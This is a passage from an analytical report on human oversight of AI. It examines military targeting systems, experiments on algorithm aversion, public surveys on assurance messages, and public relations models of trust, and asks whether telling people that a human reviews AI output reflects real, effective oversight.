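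If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them worse overseers by giving them confidence in the technology before they understand its faults. The experiment does not establish this, because it trained nobody and only compared people who already differed in knowledge. Its participants were also members of the public who knew nobody would die if they were wrong. Knowledge may help less during a long shift at a Patriot console, since the laboratory studies described earlier found complacency in experts too.

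Lushenko's evidence about American service members, mentioned earlier, concerns regulatory oversight, which is different from an operator's ability to stop a weapon. An officer might be reassured that regulators had approved a weapon and still doubt that its operator would have time to abort an attack. Officers' survey answers about a weapon may also not predict how closely they would watch it in combat. The Army wants its officers to be willing to use AI, but the Patriot crews' experience shows that willingness to use a system does not ensure effective oversight of it.

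### AI that recommends targets

Armies also use AI to recommend targets for a person to approve. These systems are not autonomous weapons as defined here, because a human is in the loop. But Balis and O'Neill suggest that if software finds, filters and interprets the information a commander sees, she may have little more influence over the result than if the software had made the decision itself.

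The most detailed public account of such a system comes from the war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation in +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found errors in about 10%. They also said the twenty-second reviews mentioned earlier served mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

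The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot easily test either account.

If the officers were right, a person approved each target, but a reviewer who checked only the target's sex had almost no chance of catching the most important mistake, a wrongly marked person, however carefully he looked. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Nearly all of them would probably have been men, so they would have passed the check.

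The reason for the hurry was also different. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming towards them. An army approving a list of suspected militants at twenty seconds each faces no such urgency, and it can take longer if it is willing to attack fewer people.

Abraham's sources said that early in the war commanders allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the sources are right, making Lavender more accurate would not have changed this rule. Balis and O'Neill's warning about misuse seems strongest here, because overseers who follow such a rule are doing what their commanders want.

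American lawmakers took up the same issues on 16 September 2026, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told them that an approval button does not by itself show that a person is in control. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

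Reviewers come under pressure to rush when software proposes more targets than they can check properly. Suppose six analysts each work twelve hours a day and each need two hours to check a target properly, so that together they can check 36 a day. If software proposes 200 a day, the army can hire more analysts, leave 164 targets alone, or cut each check to about 22 minutes. The third option requires no new analysts and skips no targets, and the army could still say that a human had approved every strike.

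Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told the hearing that AI can also help people verify intelligence and notice changes in images. In the example, software that gathered the evidence for and against each target might let an analyst check the target properly in half an hour. The army would benefit only if it used the software to improve checking as well as to find more targets. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that small changes in the input to statistical AI can greatly change its output, and that investigators may be unable to work out why a complex system made a recommendation.

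The hearing also covered a strike that may not have involved AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. American military investigators found that US forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by the time of the hearing.

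The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval installation. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An outdated record is therefore one possible explanation, but old records can mislead human planners as easily as software.

No public evidence establishes that AI helped select the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including a targeting program called the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. An American senator said there was no reason to believe AI had played any part in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for certain, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military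 Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials a week after the hearing about operations in which AI might have contributed to errors. The letter did not establish what had happened in Minab.

The Pentagon may not be well placed to find out how often AI contributes to such mistakes. In May, its inspector general reported that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on such harm, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties disclose any involvement of AI, which the law does not require. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to review past strikes to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. If it also recorded which recommendations people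 rejected, and later checked whether they were right to reject them, it could begin to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

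## Whether telling people that a human is in control raises their trust

A record of how many errors overseers catch would show whether oversight works, but people outside an organisation rarely see one. They are more likely to see an assurance message, such as a line under the bank's notice saying that a member of staff has reviewed it.

Being told that someone else has control is different from having it. The bank's employee can change the notice, while the shareholder only reads that an employee could have changed it. Having control and being told about it might each raise trust, but evidence about the employee's trust doesn't show how the message affects the shareholder's.

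### Having control oneself

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts themselves. They had found earlier that people who watch an algorithm make mistakes often go back to human forecasts, even when the human's mistakes are larger.

Participants estimated how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could also make these estimates, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, they chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their bonus. The groups differed in how much participants who chose the model could change its estimates.

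| Study | Changes allowed to the model's 20 forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of them | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference, even though 2 percentiles is only about a ninth of the model's average error and does almost nothing to correct a forecast that is off by 40. Participants who could move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average.

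These choices show reliance, which can occur without trust, but a third study came closer to measuring trust. In it, 818 people had to use the model for a first round of forecasts, and only some of them could adjust it. Those who could were more satisfied and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of the people who had not been able to adjust it. Part of that gap may exist because people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own, and so never learned how poor their own might be.

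Control also improved accuracy in the first two studies, because the chance to make changes persuaded people to use the model, which was more accurate than they were. The changes themselves often made the model's forecasts worse. In the second round of the third study, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model's forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

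A small amount of control is therefore useful when the machine is better than the person and its mistakes do little harm. It would be dangerous in a system with rare but serious errors, since people might accept the system because they have some control over it, even if that control is too weak to stop those errors. Dietvorst and colleagues also caution that larger adjustments may help when the person knows something the algorithm doesn't, as a loan officer might.

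People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In another study, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

People still want control when they trust a system. In the 392 trials of *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could delegate a task fully, check the AI's work or reject its help. They kept control, by checking or rejecting, in 79% of the trials in which they gave the AI high trust ratings and 98% of those in which they gave it low ratings.

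### Being told that someone else has control

Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan about care plans made by AI, with or without an assurance that humans stayed in the decision (*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"...*, 2021, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*). Aoki concluded that the assurance matters for public trust. The experiment did not test how well any human checked a plan.

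Telling people that a human is involved may raise their trust even if the human doesn't make the decision. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted an AI's decisions more if people had trained the AI than if an automated method had. When a human made the decision, the way the AI had been trained made no difference, so having a human at either stage seemed to be enough. Some participants wanted more, and one objected that the scientists could train the AI to be entirely unfair and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

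Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed recent evidence in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals, a scenario modelled on a system in Amsterdam. Some read that the AI handled cases alone, while others read that it only flagged suspicious rentals for a person, who evaluated them and made the final decision.

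Participants who read about the person gave higher ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, the three grounds for trust in Mayer and colleagues' model, with the largest difference in ability. The average rating for benevolence rose from −1.7 to −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, so people still doubted that the city meant them well. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people can't choose to deal with a different city government. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fairer.

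Other experiments have found no effect. Yurrita and colleagues review two in which people judged decisions with a human involved to be no fairer than fully automated ones. The human supervised every decision in one experiment and only the AI's low-confidence decisions in the other, which concerned loans. In what appears to be the loan study, people considered the process fairer when they could contest the decision, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). The right to contest a decision gives the applicant some control, so this result belongs as much with the forecasting experiments as with the assurance messages.

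The human's role may explain why the results differ. In the rental scenario the AI advised and the person decided, whereas in the experiments that showed no effect the AI decided and the person supervised. If so, "a member of our staff decides" will reassure people more than "a member of our staff oversees the system", and organisations will be tempted to describe their supervisors as making the decisions. But the experiments also used different scenarios and questions, so this explanation is a guess.

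Whether people can compare the alternatives could matter too. A study by Nagtegaal, also in that review, found that people favoured a mix of human and algorithm for complex tasks only when they saw the alternatives side by side. A shareholder who reads a single notice has no fully automated version to compare it with.

Some companies assume that customers prefer a human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that firms selling algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often go to great lengths to present it as purely human. In the paper's experiments, however, people tended to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. If customers share that preference, these firms are hiding something that customers would have liked.

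Much depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes research in which people judged algorithms about as fair as humans at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that people saw human experts as more morally trustworthy than an AI in ethical decisions, but less capable. A line about human review might therefore raise trust more in a notice about closing branches than in one about a dividend, where readers may think a computer is better at arithmetic. People's own interests also matter. *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (AIhub, 2023) reports a finding from Radboud University that people readily accept an algorithm's decision if they expect to gain from it. A shareholder expecting a large dividend may not care whether a person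 or a computer wrote the notice.

### What people say they want

People strongly favour human control when researchers ask them about it directly. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 84% agreed they would be more willing to trust an AI system if humans could correct, override or challenge its output. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

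The trouble is that respondents liked nearly every safeguard equally:

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees to use it safely | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
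| It follows international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for it | 74% |

Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and did not have to choose between safeguards, so their answers don't show that people care about human override in particular, or that they would notice if it were missing. The least popular safeguard, independent examination, is the one that could show whether the others work, since an examiner could measure how many errors a bank's reviewer catches.

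In the same survey, however, 66% of respondents relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. People may want someone to be able to correct AI without wanting to do it themselves.

Demand for reassurance seems to be growing. In the 17 countries where the University of Melbourne and KPMG could compare surveys, the share of people who said that such safeguards would make them more likely to trust AI rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. Laws that require oversight may not reassure many people unless they are publicized, because 83% of respondents in the latest survey knew of no laws that applied to AI in their country.

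Evidence on whether an assurance of human control makes people more accepting of autonomous weapons is thin. In the summary of his review, Krause writes that opposition to lethal autonomous systems falls significantly when questions supply some context and don't frame the systems as taking humans out of the loop or deciding life and death. But the American survey he relies on didn't test the effect of putting a human back in control. It asked about adversaries' weapons, as mentioned earlier, and about weapons that were a military necessity, which lowered opposition by ten percentage points.

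Open questions do not suggest an answer to respondents. Goh and Ho (2024) ran six focus groups in Singapore about driverless cars for *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations Involved in Introducing AI*. They found that, besides the core qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model, the public would consider an organisation's acclaim, collaboration, public communication and affiliation when judging its trustworthiness. Human oversight is not among the qualities they added to the model.

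This is weak evidence that oversight is not among the first things people think of. The discussions were about which organisations deserve trust, a question that naturally leads people to talk about reputation rather than who can stop the car. Mentions of safety drivers might also have been counted as comments on a developer's ability.

Some studies of trust in AI do not test human oversight directly. For *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had people rate imaginary AI companies that differed in five qualities, none of which was human oversight. Transparency and benevolence affected trust most, while reliability and data quality mattered less, perhaps because participants assumed that the technology worked. The study may have covered oversight indirectly, because the researchers defined transparency partly as how well a company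 understands its AI's decisions and how to influence them.

### Reassurance without safety

Telling people that a human is in control can raise their trust without making the system safer. When participants read that a person would decide about the holiday rentals, they rated the decision-maker's ability more highly, but nobody had measured whether that person would catch wrong accusations. Participants were comparing a human with no human, not humans who differed in how careful they were.

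The promise of human oversight can reassure lawmakers in the same way. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by giving officials and the public a false sense of security about algorithms that governments should have repaired or rejected. For example, a school might accept a faulty grading program it would otherwise reject because a teacher has to sign the results.

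One of Green's examples is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it allowed judges to use them in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. The judges' discretion made the program acceptable without improving its scores. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that may never change a sentence has no use, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

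Human review also lets an organisation praise an algorithm while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service has promoted the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that a person must review.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, though according to Green he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes this pattern of blaming human operators for a system's failure.

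An error rate that high leaves too much for any reviewer to correct. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. A detective who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones would still pass about 10 wrong matches and 4 right ones, so roughly 70% of the people he then investigated would be the wrong people.

The objection is stronger against rules that let a human reviewer make up for a bad system than against oversight in general. Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores, where people tend to override the algorithm in harmful ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improve on a machine in tasks they are better at. A reviewer who makes many minor mistakes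 can also be worth having if she prevents a few serious ones.

Green also uses "human oversight" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. People would also carry out the "institutional oversight" he wants in its place. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the agency's case.

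Defenders of oversight can reply that it can be designed well and tested. Green accepts that how far oversight can improve is an open question. He considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, or to give them tools that support a decision without recommending one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports workshops in which participants were told that overseers often fail to improve accuracy, then asked which goals an overseer could realistically achieve and how a screen could help. An overseer of an exam-grading program might be unable to regrade every paper better than the program does, but able to find answers that it could not read.

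He doubts that design will solve everything, because checking a prediction can be harder than making one and many policies never define success. The second problem is easier to fix. A bank could plant errors and measure success by how many its reviewer finds. If she finds few, the bank should not advertise her oversight.

### What an honest message would include

"A human reviews this notice" is true whether the reviewer is careful or careless. An honest message would let a shareholder tell which, as in this example: "Two accountants checked all 60 of this year's notices, for 25 minutes each on average. They changed the figures in three and withheld one. In a separate test, they found 41 of 50 errors we had planted."

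Each detail addresses a different doubt. The checkers are accountants, which suggests that they could recognise a wrong figure. The number of notices they check matters because a bank whose staff check only one in ten can still say that staff check its notices. The time they spend shows whether they only glance at a notice for twenty seconds, and the notice they withheld suggests that they have the authority to stop one.

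The number of overrides is the part most likely to mislead. A reviewer may nearly always agree with an algorithm because it is right, though some official guidance treats such a reviewer as a rubber stamp. A reviewer who often disagrees may be changing correct decisions. Suppose that 20 notices in 1,000 are wrong and two reviewers each change 30, an override rate of 3%. One corrects 18 wrong notices and changes 12 correct ones, while the other corrects 2 and changes 28 correct ones. If the bank set a target for overrides, either reviewer could meet it by changing notices at random.

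The message therefore needs some measure of whether the overrides were right, which is why the example includes the test. Even a score of 41 out of 50 would be reassuring only if the planted errors resembled real ones, and the bank could choose easy ones. An outside auditor could choose the errors instead, but of the kinds of assurance in the survey, this was the one people were least likely to say would increase their trust.

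A bank with a good reviewer would gain from publishing figures like these if readers understood them. A bank whose reviewer finds 5 errors in 50 would do better to print the short sentence. As long as both banks may print that sentence, shareholders cannot tell from it which bank they are dealing with.

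## Why public relations models of trust left oversight out

People in public relations, or in its shareholder branch, investor relations, usually write the sentence at the foot of the bank's notice. Public relations researchers have studied trust since the late 1990s, but their best-known model leaves out human oversight. This gap matters more now that software can write the notices than it did in 1999, when people wrote nearly all of them.

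### How Hon and Grunig measured trust

Public relations practitioners needed a way to show senior managers what their work was worth. *Guidelines for Measuring Relationships in Public Relations* (Hon and Grunig, 1999) proposed asking people how they saw their long-term relationship with an organisation. It divided that relationship into six elements: trust, control mutuality, satisfaction, commitment, exchange relationship and communal relationship. In an exchange relationship, each side does things for the other because it expects something back, while in a communal one it does so because it cares about the other's welfare.

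Hon and Grunig defined trust as confidence in the other party and willingness to open oneself to it, which is close to the willingness to be vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' definition. They divided it into three beliefs about an organisation:

- Integrity is the belief that the organisation is fair and just.
- Dependability is the belief that it will do what it says it will do.
- Competence is the belief that it has the ability to do what it says it will do.

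Researchers measure these beliefs by asking people how far they agree with statements about the organisation, for example that it treats people like them fairly, that it keeps its promises, and that it takes their opinions into account when it makes decisions.

A shareholder could answer such questions about her bank without knowing who or what writes its notices. If the bank has always paid the dividends it announced, she will probably call it dependable. If the bank then had software write its notices and nobody checked them, she would have no reason to change her answer until a notice turned out to be wrong.

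*Organisation‐public relationships* reports a test of all six elements in a university setting, in which two groups of people found the measure valid and reliable. This is good evidence that the questions measure something stable, but not that the list is complete, because people can only rate the statements researchers give them.

### Control over an organisation

Control mutuality, one of the six elements, sounds as if it might cover oversight. *Organizational Listening* explains that it means the parties to a relationship accept that each should be able to influence the other. The Institute for Public Relations, which published Hon and Grunig's guidelines, adds that a relationship is stable only if organisations and publics each have some control over it. Grunig and Grunig (2011) give the example of employees, who should have some control over their work because they are the experts in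 it.

Control mutuality concerns power between people, while human oversight concerns people's power over a machine. A bank might consult its shareholders about directors' pay and answer every complaint, yet let software publish its notices unread. It would have more control mutuality but less human oversight than a bank that ignores its shareholders and employs five accountants to check each notice.

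The difference is starker with weapons. Officers may be able to abort every attack a drone begins, but the civilians living under it have no influence over the army that sent it. The Pentagon promises to keep a human in the loop, but that person answers to the Pentagon, not to those civilians.

The two kinds of control can still affect each other. Shareholders with real influence could insist that the bank employ a reviewer and publish how many planted errors she finds. Green proposes that the public should approve a government algorithm before an agency uses it. This works in a similar way, because it gives outsiders power over the agency and gives the agency a reason to test its overseers.

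The use of AI may also change how much influence people think they have. *Mapping AI and Public Relations Research* (Sewu, 2026) describes a study by Oh and Ki in which people perceived significantly more control mutuality when an organisation's Twitter messages came from a human than when they came from an AI agent. This makes sense if people expect a human to pass a complaint on to someone who can act on it. But the study does not show whether people would have perceived more control mutuality if a human had supervised the AI agent.

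### Fifteen trust factors

The fullest evidence that public relations research overlooked oversight comes from Batch's doctoral thesis on Australian banks. A public inquiry had recently exposed misconduct in the industry and badly damaged trust in it. Batch wanted to know what banks would have to do for shareholders to trust notices written by AI. She first looked for a complete list of the factors that lead people to trust an organisation's online communication.

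She searched public relations journals first. When she found no agreed list of factors there, she widened the search to research on organisations and then to research on AI. She reviewed 220 references, removed 18 duplicates, and drew her factors from 27 papers. Only 4 of these were from public relations, while 17 were about organisations and 6 about AI.

She drew fifteen factors from the papers. She dropped receptivity (openness to other people's ideas) after three pilot interviews because participants could not say how it affected their trust. Shareholders gave each of the other fourteen factors a score out of 10 for its importance to trust.

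| Where the factor came from | Average above 6 | Average from 4 to 6 | Average below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations | Integrity, competence | Goodwill, transparency | Dependability, familiarity |
| Research on organisations | | Openness, discreetness | Confidence, consistency, business sense, judgement |
| Research on AI | Security | Perceived usefulness | |

Human oversight is not among the fifteen factors. The public relations factors include the three from Hon and Grunig's model, plus goodwill, transparency and familiarity. Goodwill is whether the organisation cares about the person, transparency is the opposite of secrecy, and familiarity means knowing the organisation well. Batch cites a study in which familiarity had a negative effect on shareholders in the financial industry.

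The ratings are a poor guide to which factors matter most. Dependability scored below 4, yet few people would buy shares in a bank they did not expect to do what it said. Batch reports that early participants found some factors, including all six low-scoring ones, hard to understand or too similar to others. The scores may therefore partly reflect how clear the words were.

Research on AI did not supply oversight as a factor either, but Batch's AI sources came closer to the idea than her list suggests. A study by Choi and Ji included "situation management", the user's belief that she can take back control when she wants to. Another source defined algorithmic transparency as disclosing information about algorithms so that third parties can monitor them or intervene. A third argued that users should be told when a human becomes involved in an AI process, because otherwise their trust will suffer.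 Batch discussed the last two under transparency and did not make the first a factor. Another researcher sorting the same papers might have put "human control" on the list.

Her review also cannot show that public relations researchers as a whole ignored oversight. She describes it as non-systematic, and four papers are a small sample of the field. Her searches for phrases such as "trust factors" would probably have missed an article about who should approve automated press releases. It is safer to conclude that when public relations researchers listed the grounds for trust, they did not include oversight.

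### What shareholders asked for

Batch interviewed thirty shareholders between May and August 2021, including three pilot interviews. She matched them to the population of Australian bank shareholders by age and gender, though she recruited them by convenience rather than at random. The order of her questions mattered. She first asked what made them trust online information, then had them rate the factors, and only then brought up AI.

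Before she mentioned AI, their answers fell into four themes. They trusted communication that arrived when they expected it, gave a balanced view, kept to facts, and could be checked against another source. After she told them that AI could write to shareholders, two more themes appeared. These were secure delivery, such as a message behind a login, and "human intervention", which mainly meant a final check by a person.

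So these shareholders began to ask for a human check when they learned that a human might not have written the notice. Nobody gave them a list of safeguards to agree with, so their answers are more informative than those in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, where people endorsed nearly everything. However, thirty interviews can show what kinds of things people say but not how common each view is among shareholders. The interviews also took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when few participants had probably read much AI-written text.

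Some shareholders were comfortable with AI if someone checked its work, some were comfortable without conditions, and some did not want it writing to them at all. Many accepted it for routine documents, such as half-yearly results or the notice of an annual meeting, but not for opinions or for major news such as the sale of the company. One would trust AI with statistics, which a third party could validate, but wanted "a human layer of review" for written opinions. Another wanted a person involved in anything to do with corporate, governance or financial risk.

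These distinctions are sensible and resemble what Lee and See call functional specificity, since trust varies with the task. But they may also lead shareholders to worry about the wrong part of a notice. Shareholders can easily spot an awkward sentence about the bank's prospects, but they can't tell that a dividend is wrong just by reading it.

Several shareholders also intended to check facts themselves on the stock exchange's website or with a news source they respected. This would protect them from a fake notice, but might not from a mistake in a real one. Listed companies send their announcements to the exchange, and journalists report them, so the notice, the website and the news could all repeat the same wrong figure. Unlike most shareholders, the bank's employee can compare the notice with the accounts.

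Batch turned the six themes into a framework for practitioners, who answer a yes-or-no question about each theme before releasing something written by AI. The last question is "Has human sign off occurred?" If all six answers are yes, she expects shareholders are likely to trust the communication, though she did not test this by showing them notices that passed or failed.

The question is too easy a test of oversight, because even a careless reviewer can truthfully answer yes. Batch recommends that public relations and investor relations practitioners do the checking. They are well placed to notice a misleading tone or an announcement about to go out too early, but an accountant is more likely to notice a wrong profit figure.

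### Why oversight was missing

The simplest explanation is that public relations researchers were studying trust in organisations. An employee who checks notices is part of the bank, so a shareholder who thinks the bank is competent already gives some credit to its checking, even if she doesn't know about it. On this view, the model included oversight indirectly, through its results. The holiday rental experiment described earlier offers some support, because people who read that a human would make the decision gave higher ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity.

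This explanation is convincing but incomplete. A model that measures only results cannot show what caused them, and the trust scales for automation have the same weakness.

Hon and Grunig also measured relationships by asking outsiders about them. Members of the public can say whether a company keeps its promises, but they rarely know who approves its press releases. Most people could only have guessed at the answers to questions about oversight, so leaving those questions out was reasonable.

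Public relations experts did consider oversight when they advised managers, rather than when they surveyed the public. The Institute for Public Relations' *Guidelines for Measuring Trust in Organizations* (2013) recommends that chief executives set up a transparency process with an oversight committee. That committee would oversee the company's openness, not its software. In an earlier version, Paine (2003) called measuring trust a critical component of corporate governance. Paine noted that there was then little research specifically on trust in organisations, and that companies relied on surveys of customer loyalty and staff morale.

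Another explanation is that people already wrote and reviewed communication, so human oversight contributed to trust without needing a separate name. A press release normally passed from a writer to a manager and often to a lawyer, so researchers had no reason to ask whether a person was involved. Batch's interviews fit this explanation well, since interviewees asked for a human check only after she introduced AI. She also found that shareholders put more trust in official communication, which she connects with the legal and public relations staff who review and approve it.

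By the time Batch wrote her thesis, though, this explanation was becoming outdated. She cites research from 2015 on software that turned financial data into news stories as the data arrived. Public relations researchers could have asked, several years before she did, who checked such stories.

Public relations researchers may have left oversight out of their models of trust because so few of them were studying AI. Sewu searched nine journals for articles about AI and public relations and found none from 2016 or 2017. She found 16 from 2018 to 2022, including only 3 in 2022. The number then rose to 12 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 42 in 2025, with another 8 in January 2026. Of the 100 articles, 84 appeared after 2022, the year Batch submitted her thesis.

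The field's small size explains why public relations research was slow, but not why Batch drew no factor for oversight from the much larger literature on trust in AI. Her definition of trust probably mattered more, because she took it from Mayer and colleagues, who defined trust without regard to monitoring or control.

Given these explanations, the omission of oversight seems reasonable in 1999 but less so by 2022. By then, researchers in other fields had begun to test whether human oversight affects trust, as Aoki did with AI care plans in Japan.

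### Research since 2022

Sewu's thesis provides data for checking whether the gap has closed. She and a second coder recorded which of six ethical topics each of the 100 articles explicitly discussed.

| Ethical topic | Articles that discussed it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Trust | 88 |
| Transparency | 61 |
| Bias | 58 |
| Privacy | 51 |
| Governance | 18 |
| Inclusivity | 10 |

Sewu had no separate category for oversight and placed it under governance, along with company policies, regulation and accountability. Trust was discussed in 88 articles and governance in only 18. Between 6 and 18 articles discussed both, so at least 70 discussed trust without governance.

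The governance figure is not a count of articles on human oversight, because some of the 18 may be about regulation and never mention a reviewer, while articles outside the 18 may describe human review as a matter of trust or transparency. Sewu took her six topics from earlier writing on AI and public relations ethics, so a subject not yet singled out there could not appear in her results, however often the articles mentioned it. Batch's shareholders could not rate oversight for much the same reason.

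Even among the 12 articles mainly about AI ethics and governance, only 2 counted as discussing governance, while 11 discussed bias. Sewu's breakdown by subject needs some caution because several of her percentages do not match the numbers of articles she lists for the subjects concerned. Her overall totals do not have this problem, and they support her conclusion that researchers have paid much more attention to trust and transparency than to who is accountable for AI.

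Few of these researchers used the older models of trust. Of the 90 articles that named a theory, only 5 used the theory of relationships between organisations and publics, which Hon and Grunig's measures are part of. The most common theories, with 9 articles each, concerned how organisations should respond to crises and why people adopt new technology. Sewu suggests that theories designed for human communication may need to change now that AI can write messages and reply to people. If so few researchers use the relationship models, those models may go out of use before anyone revises them.

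The articles also often left unclear what a human would be overseeing. Just over half discussed generative AI such as ChatGPT, and about a third discussed chatbots, but 37 did not specify any AI tool. "Human oversight of AI in public relations" could mean reading a press release before it goes out, or it could mean supervising a chatbot that answers thousands of customers at once, too many for anyone to approve each reply in time.

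### Crisis messages with a human reviewer

Some newer work connects oversight with trust directly. Yang Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes surveys of the public and of crisis communication professionals in the United States and the United Kingdom. The Arthur W. Page Center at Penn State University supported the project. Members of the public wanted to know when AI had helped write an emergency message. Clear disclosure raised their trust, especially when the message highlighted human oversight.

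In Britain, people who trusted AI more also trusted the organisation more. In the United States, they were more likely to recommend or share its messages. Sharing helps in an emergency if the message is right, but it would also spread a warning that gives the wrong evacuation route.

This is the closest public relations research comes to testing the bank's assurance message. Cheng's account gives no figures, so the effect could be large or slight. The effect also reflects two pieces of information, that AI was involved and that a human oversaw it. The second may reassure readers mainly by answering a worry that the first raised. If a bank's shareholders assume that people write its notices, the bank might gain nothing by telling them that a person has checked the software.

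Cheng and her colleagues also drew up a "Human-in-the-Loop Ethical Protocol", under which a human expert reviews every AI-generated message for accuracy, ethics and empathy. This would be hard to do during a disaster. Suppose a flood agency's software drafts 60 messages an hour for two experts to review. Each expert has two minutes per message, enough to correct a cold tone but perhaps not to find out whether a bridge is still open. The agency could hold messages until someone has checked them properly, but a late flood warning can be as harmful as a wrong one. It might do better to have experts approve standard wording before the flood, so that they can use their two minutes to check the place names and times.

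The professionals in Cheng's surveys were aware of AI's risks. Those who used it more often worried more about being replaced and about errors, such as violations of privacy. Their worry does not necessarily mean that they checked its work more carefully, and the same was true of the software developers who knew of security problems with AI agents.

### A rule for practitioners or a part of trust

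Public relations writers now often recommend human oversight, but usually as a rule for practitioners to follow. Cheng's protocol and the sign-off question in Batch's framework are both examples. Sewu reports that several scholars call for "human-in-the-loop" models, in which a human practitioner keeps final responsibility even when AI does the work. These models protect the profession's integrity only if the practitioner can oversee the work properly. If a press officer has to sign 200 AI-written releases a day, the rule mainly determines who is blamed, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

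Professional codes provide more general rules. According to Sewu, scholars often treat the Public Relations Society of America's code of ethics as a baseline for principles such as honesty and fairness, but argue that it needs adapting for AI. She cites research in which many professionals said they lacked clear ethical guidelines for using AI tools. A duty of honesty is already somewhat relevant to assurance messages that are true but imply more care than the reviewer took. A code adapted for AI could specify what a reviewer must do before a company may publish an assurance message.

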